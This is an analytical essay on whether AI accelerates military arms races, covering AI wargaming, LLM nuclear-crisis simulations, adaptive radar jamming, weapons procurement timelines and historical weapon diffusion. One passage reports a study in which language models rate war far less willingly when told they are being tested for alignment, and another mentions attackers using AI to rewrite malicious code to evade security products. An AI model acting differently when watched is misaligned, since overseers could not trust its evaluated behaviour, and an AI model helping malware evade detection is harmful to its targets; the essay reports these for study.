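*Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps competition, scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, in which service members play against an AI from the company Strategy Robot. The games involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups, and the AI uses computational game theory instead of following a script. If it beats the humans, it may have found tactics that would work at sea, or it may just be better at exploiting the game software. Finding out which would require trying the winning tactics in a live exercise.

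Supporters of AI wargaming reply that games are not meant to predict anything. "The goal isn't to find 'the answer'," Andrew Mara of APL told Breaking Defense. Mara wants AI games to produce strange outcomes and recurring patterns for people to think about. Even a poor simulator can help staff find things to investigate. If one side keeps losing because of a fuel depot that nobody had thought to defend, they can check the depot.

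Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, agrees that professional games study how people make decisions more than who wins, but sees this as a reason not to use AI as players. Human players hold grudges, forget things and care about survival, as do the people who make decisions in real wars. Panda and Reddie similarly argue that games between language models provide data about language models. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, advise referees and analyse transcripts.

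This objection is strong for a game about whether a president would back down, but much weaker for one about whether a decoy would fool a missile, because the players' temperaments hardly matter there. Many questions about countermeasures are like the decoy question, and for those the bigger worry is whether the game models the physics accurately.

Mara's reply does not cover everything the Pentagon wants, either. The Air Force asked for a system that provides "a winning force design", which sounds like an answer. Once officials use the results to choose which weapons to buy, it matters whether the simulator is correct. Commanders may already be using language models this way in real operations. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the US military used Claude to simulate battle scenarios before the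 2026 strikes on Iran. The military has not disclosed how it used Claude for this or what difference the simulations made.

### Escalation in games played by AI

Experiments with simulated nuclear crises show that results can depend heavily on how the game is set up. An early one, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, tested five language models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight AI-run countries spent fourteen simulated days choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. All the models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and all tended to build up arms. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that peaceful actions were still more common and that violent or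 nuclear ones were rare outliers.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and longer games in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The two sides moved simultaneously and had thirty options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident was told about it.

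At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In 76 percent of games, a model threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

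Deadlines seemed to affect the results a great deal. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and never won in games without a deadline, but it used them in every game with one and won 75 percent of those games. Claude won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline. The deadline games also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot attribute the whole change to time pressure.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results but did not get them. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute, and let the players set their own goals. The crisis ended without war. They then gave Red some new tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis again ended without war. The players started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

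League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives and not from the models. Panda and Reddie favour another explanation, that models learn from a literature on nuclear strategy that is full of threats and resolve and contains little about backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they let players describe their moves freely, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu. They say their games cannot settle the question. It would help to run Payne's scenarios a few hundred times each with and without an explicit goal, which AI players make practical.

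Telling a language model that it is being tested for alignment can make it less willing to start a war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, which varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it, giving 12,800 judgments. Adding the sentence lowered every model's rating, and the average fell from about 21 to 7. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 of them with it.

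A planner who ran 10,000 games with the same instructions would therefore get 10,000 results that depended on the same wording. Such errors could also feed an arms race. If a defence ministry took the 95 percent figure as a forecast of a rival government's behaviour, it might order weapons and defences against a threat it had greatly overestimated, and the rival might respond. Payne does not recommend using the results this way, and argues that researchers must first calibrate the models against known human behaviour. That will be difficult for nuclear war, because nuclear powers have never fought one against each other.

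### Jamming an unfamiliar radar

AI could shorten the search for countermeasures more directly in electronic warfare. An aircraft's receiver picks up pulses from an enemy radar and measures features such as their frequency, length and spacing. A computer compares these with a library of known radars and chooses the jamming technique that engineers have prepared for the closest match. The jammer might drown the radar in noise or send false echoes that make the aircraft appear to be somewhere else.

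This works badly against a radar that is missing from the library. The crew has to record the signal and bring it home. Analysts then work out what the radar was doing, engineers devise and test a response, and technicians load it onto the aircraft. The process can take weeks or months. The delay is more harmful against modern radars because operators can change a radar's signals with software, and armies often keep some signals secret until a war starts.

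An adaptive jammer is meant to do the same work during the flight. It infers from the pattern of pulses whether the radar is searching for targets or tracking one, generates a signal that might disrupt it, and checks the effect. If the radar keeps tracking the aircraft, the jammer generates a different one. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started a programme to do this against radio communications in 2010. In 2012 it started another, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, to generate countermeasures to unknown radars in real time.

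Suppose an enemy changes its radar signals every *C* days and finding a countermeasure takes *R* days. The jammer has an up-to-date countermeasure for a fraction 1 − *R*/*C* of the time, or never if *R* is larger than *C*. If the signals change every ninety days and finding a countermeasure takes sixty, the jamming works a third of the time. If finding one takes a minute, the jamming works almost all the time. If the enemy starts changing its signals every thirty days, the sixty-day process never produces a countermeasure in time, but the one-minute process still works almost all the time.

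That is a far bigger improvement than anything in the design of missiles or bearings, but the one-minute figure is an assumption. Neither the United States nor China publishes how quickly its jammers respond to real enemy radars. The jammer also has to judge from a distance whether its signal worked, and a radar operator might fool it by pretending to lose the target. Software cannot make the jammer transmit on frequencies its antenna does not cover or use more power than the aircraft has. A new radar outside those limits would still require new hardware, with the usual delays.

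China is interested in the same methods. Its 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and Chinese engineers publish openly on what both countries call cognitive electronic warfare. The Chinese radar-jamming suite that Anthropic discovered suggests some of this work has moved beyond journal articles, although the suite ran in simulation. If both sides automate, the radar can also change its signals in response to the jamming, and the two machines could go through many rounds of adaptation in a single flight. People had to work out each response by hand in 1940–45, and they often still do in Ukraine.

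DARPA's programmes began long before today's language models, so faster jamming is not due entirely to recent AI. Language models may help more on the ground, by writing and testing the software. Either way, electronic warfare supports premise 1 better than wargaming does, because a jammer can detect within seconds whether a response has failed.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

In software, attackers and defenders can both test their work almost instantly. An attacker looks for a flaw in a program and writes code to exploit it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and get everyone to install it. AI can speed up nearly all of this work except getting everyone to install the patch.

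DARPA tested AI for cyber defense in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a fix, which can take human programmers days or weeks. Models have since become much better at this work.

Publishing a correction also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what was wrong. Suppose attackers take a week to work out an attack this way, and a navy takes 30 days to install the correction on its ships. The ships are exposed for 23 days. If AI cuts the attackers' week to an hour, the ships are exposed for almost 30 days, however quickly the defender wrote the correction. Defenders gain more from AI where they can install corrections immediately, as a company can on its own servers, or where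 they find the flaws before releasing the software.

In the Russian-speaking operation that Anthropic reported, AI rewrote malicious code whenever security products detected it, so the attackers could revise the code many times before the defenders knew of the threat. They could do this because they had the security products to test against, whereas an engineer designing a jammer seldom has the enemy's radar to test it on.

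## From a faster design to a weapon in service

Premise 2 is that when AI shortens research and design, the armed forces get new weapons sooner. If a programme would take *T* years without AI, and AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the programme takes *T*(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) years. The ten-year programme described earlier, in which AI speeds up 40 percent of the work tenfold, still takes 6.4 years. Speeding up that 40 percent by another factor of ten would save only about four more months, while shortening the other six years of work by a quarter would save eighteen months.

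A software update for a drone might take eight weeks, six of them for coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 0.6 weeks and the whole update takes 2.6 weeks. The update is then about three times as fast, compared with 1.6 times for the ten-year programme, so AI speeds up development most where software makes up most of the work.

The formula assumes that stages happen one after another. If programmers work alongside people building an engine, and the engine takes longer, faster programming does not finish the weapon sooner. The share *f* should therefore count only the time when the rest of the programme is waiting for the work that AI speeds up. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the contractor for the Navy's new air-defence radar builds it faster than shipyards build the ships that will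 carry it. The Navy therefore leases a storage site, which now holds eight finished radars. Using AI to design the next radar in half the time would not get it to sea any sooner, because it would still have to wait for a ship.

### How long recent programmes took

GAO also gives official dates for when the Pentagon's most expensive weapons reach initial capability, the point at which the first units can use and maintain them. The 43 programmes that had reached it took an average of 132 months, or eleven years. Another 17 had not yet reached it, and their expected average was 149 months. The remaining 15 had a classified date or none. GAO expects the average to rise.

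Those averages don't separate design from testing and production. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) gives dates for two older weapons, and GAO gives similar dates for the Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile, the LRSO. These dates roughly divide each programme into the time before and after its first test. The last column shows how long each programme would have taken if everything before the first test had gone ten times faster.

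| Weapon | Start | First tests | In service | Actual or planned length | Length with a tenfold speed-up before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD missile defence | 1992 | 1995 | 2008 | 16 years | 13.3 years |
| MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter | 2012 | 2013 | 2019 | 7 years | 6.1 years |
| LRSO cruise missile | about 2021 | October 2024 | November 2030 (planned) | nearly 10 years | about 6.5 years |

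This division is crude, because engineers went on developing the Fire Scout during its six years of tests, and AI could have shortened some of that work. The LRSO's start date is also debatable. Costlow and colleagues wrote that the Air Force would spend more than a decade developing the missile before producing any. That presumably includes work done before 2021, and would give AI more to speed up. But a faster design phase can also make testing take longer. THAAD failed its tests for years, and its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame.

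The LRSO's recent delays had little to do with design. By early 2026 the Air Force had completed nine test flights and had 27 more to fly before September 2027, so it would have to fly more than twice as often as before. The old aircraft that support the tests were often not ready to fly, which pushed initial capability back by four months. Air Force leaders also stretched production by a year because money was short. The Department of Energy is developing the warhead, the W80-4, in parallel and expects to finish the first production unit in fiscal year 2027. Aires Tide first flew less than eight months after work began, but the LRSO's first test flights came about six years before its planned entry into service.

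Other programmes have delays that AI might well reduce. The Navy's new anti-radar missile, AARGM-ER, was due in July 2024 and is now due in September 2026, mainly because of software problems. Software makes up only 0.6 percent of its cost, so the budget is a poor guide to *f*. The contractor for HACM, a hypersonic cruise missile, shares one pool of programmers among several programmes and has missed its productivity targets. If AI agents could do part of that work, the programme might save months. Those months would matter, because officials told GAO that the schedule had effectively no slack left, and the Air Force has already cut the planned test flights from seven to five.

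Software can be delayed for reasons other than writing the code. The team for Sentinel, the new US intercontinental missile, has written about 18 percent of its code, and the total has hardly changed since late 2024 because the engineers went back to work out what the software had to do. The Air Force is also still designing the silos and doesn't plan to launch a missile from one until 2030. OCX, the new ground control system for GPS satellites, is largely software, yet it had been in development for more than thirteen years and had cost over $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO had found in 2019 that the programme was not incorporating feedback from its users, so unresolved problems piled up. The eight-week drone update therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that software gives AI the most room to shorten a cycle when the software's users can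 quickly say whether it works.

The Pentagon has a fast-track process for expensive weapons that limits prototyping or fielding to five years. Of 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with technologies that were not ready. One programme, to put new engines on the B-52 bomber, is now expected to take 14 years to reach initial capability. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years. This suggests that if researchers used AI to get a technology working before a programme began, the programme might go faster even if the Pentagon didn't change how it buys weapons.

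### Eight obstacles to adoption

Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, wrote the study for the Carnegie Endowment. He sorted the obstacles into eight kinds: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. The study is about how fast the US military can adopt autonomous drones, a narrower question than how fast it can field weapons designed with AI, but most of the obstacles would affect both.

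Of these problems, AI research is most likely to reduce the technical ones. For instance, image-recognition software small enough to run on a drone performs about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions, but better software and chips should narrow that gap. Engineers also lack training data from battlefields, which is harder to fix because enemies will deliberately behave in ways the data doesn't cover.

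An army can buy a new weapon and then waste it because of its culture. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow, which took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather the Apaches could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat, but the Army kept the scheme until 2025. The Army named Steckler's own squadron the top aviation battalion of 2021, partly for persisting with the scheme. Officers who expect rewards for reporting success have little reason to report that a new system is useless, and faster design would give them more systems whose faults they have little reason to report.

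Bureaucracy slowed the Pentagon's Replicator Initiative. In 2023 the Pentagon promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. The money came through the existing budgets of the armed services, which insisted on their usual contracts. A committee drawn from the services chose the drones, and most of those delivered were Switchblades at roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Two offices then had to manage the purchase, one for the aircraft and one for its munition.

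Political obstacles keep old weapons in service. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire its Global Hawk drones and spend the money on something better suited to a battlefield with heavy jamming, but Congress has repeatedly refused.

Industrial capacity limits how many weapons a country can make, however good the design is. American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths, and China is on track to control the market for the simpler chips that handle a drone's flight and communications. One manufacturer said that avoiding Chinese components made drones a hundred times more expensive. AI can make these supply problems worse. A company that builds unmanned ships told Steckler that it competes for engines with the builders of AI data centres, who buy the same engines in bulk for their generators.

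Testing is the obstacle that governments can most easily cut, but doing so adds risk. Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it can now do so in as little as two weeks because of new rules, not AI. A Ukrainian soldier explained why the risk was acceptable: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for a cheap drone with a pilot, but an air force can't treat a nuclear missile the same way. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its testing office to cut nearly 74 percent of its staff, which could lead to fewer tests or longer queues for them. If AI doubles the number of designs that reach this stage, the queues will be longer still.

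Integration means teaching units to use a weapon and fitting it in with everything else they have. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a US warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat, even though the update was finished and required no manufacturing. Even familiar weapons take time to integrate. The United States agreed in May 2023 to the transfer of F-16 fighters to Ukraine, the first ones arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to use them to much effect.

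Requiring permission to fire has little bearing on the arms-race cycle, because it slows the use of a weapon once an army has it but doesn't affect how soon the army gets it. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

Some military AI is already in service despite these obstacles. A US intelligence official said that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude to the same system, Maven, raised it to 5,000. Maven had been in development since 2017, so people already knew how to use it when Claude was added. This is the most favourable case for premise 2, because developers were adding software to a system already in service.

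A war can also remove obstacles to fielding new hardware. SpektreWorks, a small American company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, and the military was flying it in combat less than a year later. The company had reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed drone, so it already knew the basic design worked. Steckler expects a major war with a country like China would reduce most of the obstacles, but thinks it might come too suddenly for the United States to build factories and retrain its forces.

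### Attempts to clear the way

The Pentagon has tried to remove several of these obstacles by order. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The memo tells officials to measure cycle time and to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. It created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. An office that refuses a request for data from the Pentagon's AI chief has seven days to justify the refusal. In a speech that month, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the Pentagon would now treat barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks".

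The memo also set up seven projects, each with one leader, and gave them six months to show something to the people who would use it. Open Arsenal, the project most relevant to arms races, aims to turn technical intelligence, such as an analysis of a captured weapon, "into weapons in hours not years". Hours might be realistic for a jamming signal or a piece of attack software, but nobody can build and test a new missile that fast.

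These orders deal mainly with bureaucracy, and to some extent with culture and testing. But the board cannot waive the US statute that requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. The board also cannot produce batteries or make an old aircraft ready to fly. A demonstration after six months is still far from fielding. Replicator had high-level support too, and Steckler cites a 2011 Army history which found that half a century of reforms had brought only minor improvements. GAO's data on individual programmes mostly date from the month of the memo, so we can't tell from them whether this attempt is going better.

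China's army seems to want the same speed. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the army published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the ones they reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The army especially wanted commercial suppliers that had not worked with it before, because the big defence conglomerates had struggled with this kind of technology. Many requests were for ways to counter American strengths, such as by finding ships and submarines or counteracting satellites. One was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

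China's deadlines of three to six months are better compared with the Pentagon's six-month demonstrations than with the eleven years of an American programme, and on that comparison the two countries look much alike. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, and they suggest that many of the contracts were for experiments. The requests are also unclassified, and a deadline in a request doesn't show that anybody met it. The requests are decent evidence that China is trying many small AI projects quickly, which could matter for software countermeasures, but they tell us almost nothing about how long China takes to field a missile or a submarine.

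### Could a small actor overtake a slow army?

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of very rapid AI progress, argues in *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage* that it could be dangerous if AI makes technology advance much faster while armies remain slow to buy new equipment. If technology advances 30 times faster than in recent history, an army that takes three years to buy new equipment will be about 90 years out of date, measured at the old pace of progress. Even a one-year delay would leave it 30 years behind.

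The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on its military. Davidson suggests that someone with technology 30 to 100 years more advanced might defeat it with a hundredth of that, or $10 billion. A private company might do it, or a group inside the government that bypassed normal procurement rules. Legitimate governments would not take the opportunity, because only their armed forces have the authority to buy weapons and the armed forces are slow.

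If progress is *a* times faster than before, the army needs *D* years to field a new technology and the challenger needs *d* years, the gap between them is *a*(*D* − *d*) years. Davidson's figure of 90 years is 30 × (3 − 0), which assumes that the challenger can field a new weapon immediately. If the challenger needs two years to test and build its weapons, the gap falls to 30 years. If it needs three, there is no gap. But three years is an optimistic estimate for the US military, whose large programmes take eleven years, and a longer delay there would widen the gap.

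The factor of 30 also depends on strong assumptions. By the speed-up formula, AI can make a programme 30 times faster only if it speeds up at least 97 percent of the work. If it speeds up only 40 percent, the programme can become at most 1.7 times faster. Running more projects at once could produce more inventions each year without making any project faster, but a 90-year lead would require many generations of technology, each building on the last. The scenario therefore requires factories and laboratories to speed up nearly as much as the designers. The army's three years would then consist almost entirely of paperwork, habit and training. Ukraine has shown that a frightened government can get rid of much of the paperwork, although it had time to do so because it survived the first attack.

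The $10 billion cost estimate is a guess, though not an absurd one. That sum would not buy much at present prices. GAO reports the LRSO's software cost as $194 million, or 1.22 percent of the total, which implies a total of about $16 billion for 1,087 missiles without their warheads. But today's missile prices are weak evidence of what weapons will cost decades later, and SpektreWorks got LUCAS into combat with a contract worth only $30 million.

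Davidson's argument also assumes that the challenger could test and mass-produce its weapons without anyone noticing in time, and this is its weakest assumption. The LRSO needs 36 test flights before its operational trials. The Army's new Precision Strike Missile had eleven before production began, and it still failed some of its operational tests. Satellites and radar can detect missile launches, so a private company could hardly carry out that many tests in secret. It could do more of the work in simulation, but simulations are least reliable for designs unlike anything built before, and a weapon 90 years ahead of its time would be an extreme example.

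Mass production would be even harder to hide. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, or about 270,000 in a month of fighting at that rate. Only a small number of suppliers sell the motors and batteries, and many of them are in China, so an order that large would probably attract attention long before the drones were ready. A weapon that was decisive in small numbers, if one existed, would avoid this difficulty.

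A group inside the government would find secrecy easier than a company would. GAO's totals leave out classified programmes, which make up a substantial part of military spending. Officials in one of these programmes could run a test on a military range without explaining themselves to outsiders. Nuclear weapons would also give less protection against such a group. A foreign attacker with superior drones would still have to fear retaliation from old but working missiles, but a government can't threaten a nuclear strike on its own capital to stop a coup.

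Attack software doesn't need a factory or a test range. A challenger could test it on copies of the army's programs and then use it everywhere at once. The argument is strongest for this kind of weapon, though a challenger who had disabled an army's communications would still need people or machines to take control of the country.

To reduce the danger, Davidson proposes speeding up military procurement, probably by automating it, or slowing technology down until procurement catches up. Automation could shorten an army's paperwork, but if it also meant dropping tests, the army might find out only in combat that its new weapons didn't work. Another proposal is better monitoring for secret weapons projects, which should work best against physical weapons because tests and orders for parts can be detected.

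## How long rivals have taken to copy weapons

Premise 3 is that rivals will copy and counter new weapons faster, so advantages won't last as long. The historical test can begin with copying, because it is easier to date than countering. The causes of the delay matter as well as its length, because AI can help an engineer who is stuck on a design but does little for a government that hasn't yet decided to build anything.

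### Two centuries of adoption dates

The Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars and military power, now has a record of when states adopted new kinds of weapons. Hariri and Wingender (2025) describe in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* how they compiled it from about 500 sources, including arms makers' trade registers, declassified intelligence reports and newspaper stories about arms deals. Their draft covers 29 technologies from 1816 to 2023, in seven categories: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, combat helicopters and armed drones.

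Hariri and Wingender count a state as having adopted a weapon in the first year in which its army, police or another branch of government is armed with it. Prototypes and manufacturers' samples don't count, but imported weapons do. An air force with a dozen jets counts the same as one with a thousand. Hariri and Wingender defend this by pointing out that armed forces tend to replace an old weapon quickly once they have chosen a new one. Russia adopted the Mosin-Nagant rifle in 1891, and within five years its factories had made two million, enough for every soldier. The Royal Navy began putting copper sheathing on its largest ships in 1779 and had covered the whole fleet by 1786, when only 3 percent of merchant ships had it. But rifles are cheap, and a navy can nail copper to a ship it already owns. A state may get its first squadron of a new fighter aircraft years before it has enough of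 them to make a military difference.

The spread of a new weapon usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few states adopt it early, most of the others follow in a rush once it has proved effective, and a few hold out. Prussia pioneered the breech-loading rifle, which a soldier could reload lying down and fire three to five times as fast as a muzzle-loader. Only a few of Prussia's allies copied it before Prussia beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 nearly every state had breech-loaders. The Prussian army had used the rifle since the 1840s, so other governments took about twenty years to be convinced and about four to re-equip. Faster design would have sped up only the re-equipping, though a good wargame might have convinced governments sooner.

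The French 75-millimetre field gun, adopted in 1898, is a more typical example. Its barrel slid back on its carriage after each shot and then returned to position, so the crew could fire again without re-aiming. Germany adopted a comparable gun, made by Krupp, in 1904, an adoption lag of six years. Engineering probably didn't take up all of that time, because Germany had begun buying a new field gun without the sliding barrel in 1896 and had good reason not to scrap it two years later.

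The leading military powers (those of Western Europe, Russia and the United States) adopted new weapons an average of five to ten years after the first adopter. These averages count a lag of zero for each weapon a country adopted first, so they understate how long it took to copy a rival. For example, a country that led in a quarter of the technologies and averaged 7.5 years overall would have taken an average of 10 years when it followed another country.

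Hariri and Wingender also looked for conditions that went with faster adoption, using about a thousand country-technology pairs. The table shows how many years sooner countries adopted a weapon under each condition. The second column treats each condition alone, the third includes all five together, and the last also allows for each country's usual speed of adoption. An asterisk marks a result too small to distinguish from chance.

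| Condition | Alone | All five together | Also allowing for the country's usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At war within ten years of the weapon's introduction | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| A neighbour adopted it within ten years | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Above-median material strength | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1* |
| Above-median income per person | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3* |
| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3* | −0.2* |

Strength and income drop out in the last column largely because countries seldom change their rank in either, leaving little variation to study. War and a well-armed neighbour are still associated with adoption about three years sooner. That is close to the 3.6 years that a tenfold speed-up in design saved in the ten-year programme described earlier. A frightened government may therefore save about as much time as a very good design tool would, and a study of AI's effect would have to separate the two effects.

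These are only correlations, however. A state that plans a war may buy new weapons first, so the war would not have caused the purchase. Better-armed states may also be more willing to fight. In the same data, states that started wars with better arms than their targets won 89 percent of them, while those with worse arms won 50 percent. Neighbours often have the same suppliers as well as disputes with each other. The analysis also leaves out states that never adopted a weapon, and these might be the ones that tried to copy it and failed.

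Adoption dates include imported weapons, so they may be a poor measure of what a country's own engineers could build. Hariri and Wingender note in *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, on The Journal of Politics blog, that rulers in developing countries often acquired sophisticated arms while the rest of the country was at an early stage of development. AI design tools would not change how fast such a ruler could buy a tank.

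Hariri and Wingender's final article, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023*, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in April 2026. It covers 31 technologies in eight categories, including additions such as ballistic missiles, so the draft's lags and correlations may have shifted slightly. The draft excludes warships, nuclear weapons, missile defences and equipment that isn't itself lethal, such as radar, so it contains nothing about how fast states found countermeasures. It also doesn't report whether lags have shortened since 1816, which would be the most useful fact for premise 3. The best-documented races between great powers fall mostly outside the data and have to be studied one at a time.

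### The Dreadnought

HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906 with ten 12-inch guns and steam turbines instead of piston engines. It had the firepower of two or three older battleships. Germany's first ship of the same type, the *Nassau*, followed in October 1909, two years and ten months later. It still had piston engines, and its guns were 11-inch. Germany's first battleship with turbines, the *Kaiser*, entered service in August 1912, when Britain already had the *Orion*, with 13.5-inch guns.

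Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, estimate that Germany needed three to five years to copy the Dreadnought and argue that Germany then moved ahead in some respects. Six inches of Krupp armour was about as effective as eight inches of British armour. By their count, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Hit rates also depend on visibility and training, so the similar rates are only rough evidence that the equipment was equally good.

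Germany could have started sooner. Its shipyards had known about the idea of a battleship with only big guns since 1903 but kept producing obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, opposed larger ships because he feared their cost would break up the coalition that voted for his budgets. He also obstructed German research on turbines. Once he changed his policy, industry caught up quickly. He persuaded a British company to build a turbine factory in Germany, and by 1910–11 German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines. The navy also bought a British rangefinder to compare with its own.

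The slowest part of the German response was probably widening the Kiel Canal, which let the fleet move between the Baltic and the North Sea without sailing around Denmark. Dreadnoughts were too big for it. The work began in 1907 and finished in June 1914, and better ship design would not have sped it up.

### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. As with the ironclads, catching up took much longer than making a first copy. The United States had about 170 bombs at the end of 1949, and by the usual estimates the Soviet stockpile did not overtake the American one until the late 1970s.

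Soviet engineers had exceptional help with the design. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States would drop on Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Soviet physicists had ideas for a lighter and more powerful bomb, which they tested in 1951, but Stalin's police chief Lavrenti Beria, who ran the project, wanted the design known to work. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown that an atomic bomb was possible. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) points out that using a new weapon shows every rival that it is feasible.

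The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without its spies by 1951 or 1952, so by his estimate espionage saved two or three years out of six or seven. The Soviet case is a useful comparison for AI because the Soviets received a complete, working design before the Americans had tested it, which is about the most any design tool could provide. They still needed four years, mainly to find uranium, build a reactor and produce enough plutonium. The spies also helped with some of that work, so the design alone saved less time than espionage did as a whole.

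Some American forecasters expected the nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years, partly because he believed they lacked good uranium ore. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had predicted three or four years, which was about right. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. It repeated that estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test, although an American aircraft had already picked up the fallout. The ore shortage was real, but the Soviet government was desperate for a bomb and mined poor ore in Central Asia and occupied Germany, often with forced labour, so the shortage delayed it less than it would have delayed a company.

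The hydrogen bomb took less time to copy. The United States tested its first on 1 November 1952. The device weighed more than seventy tonnes and needed a refrigeration plant. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion, but its design was different and more limited. On 22 November 1955, three years after the American test, a Soviet aircraft dropped a true two-stage hydrogen bomb. The United States did not drop one from an aircraft until May 1956, so the Soviets were arguably first with a usable weapon of this kind.

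Fuchs could not have supplied the key idea for the two-stage bomb, because the Americans came up with it only in 1951, after his arrest. Most historians think the Soviets worked it out independently. They took less time to match the American hydrogen bomb than they had taken to match the atomic bomb, for which they had a stolen design. By the 1950s they already had reactors, uranium plants and a team that had built bombs.

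France, by contrast, had the facilities to build a hydrogen bomb but was missing an idea. It tested an atomic bomb in February 1960 but no hydrogen bomb until August 1968, while China got from one to the other in thirty-two months, between October 1964 and June 1967. According to Pierre Billaud, one of the scientists on the French project, a hint from a British colleague in 1967 confirmed which of the proposals under consideration was right, and the test followed within a year. AI might remove delays caused by a missing idea.

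### China's stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft are shaped and coated so that they reflect little radar energy back to its source. The first, the American F-117, was operational by 1983. The F-22, built for air combat, followed in 2005. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, thirty-four years after the F-117 and twelve after the F-22. Brow compared stealth with early-warning radar and the atomic bomb, and found that stealth gave its owner the longest advantage.

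The theory was never much of a secret. In 1962, a Soviet physicist published an explanation of how to reduce radar reflections. The Soviet Union did not build an aircraft on that principle, although it had the paper long before the United States built one.

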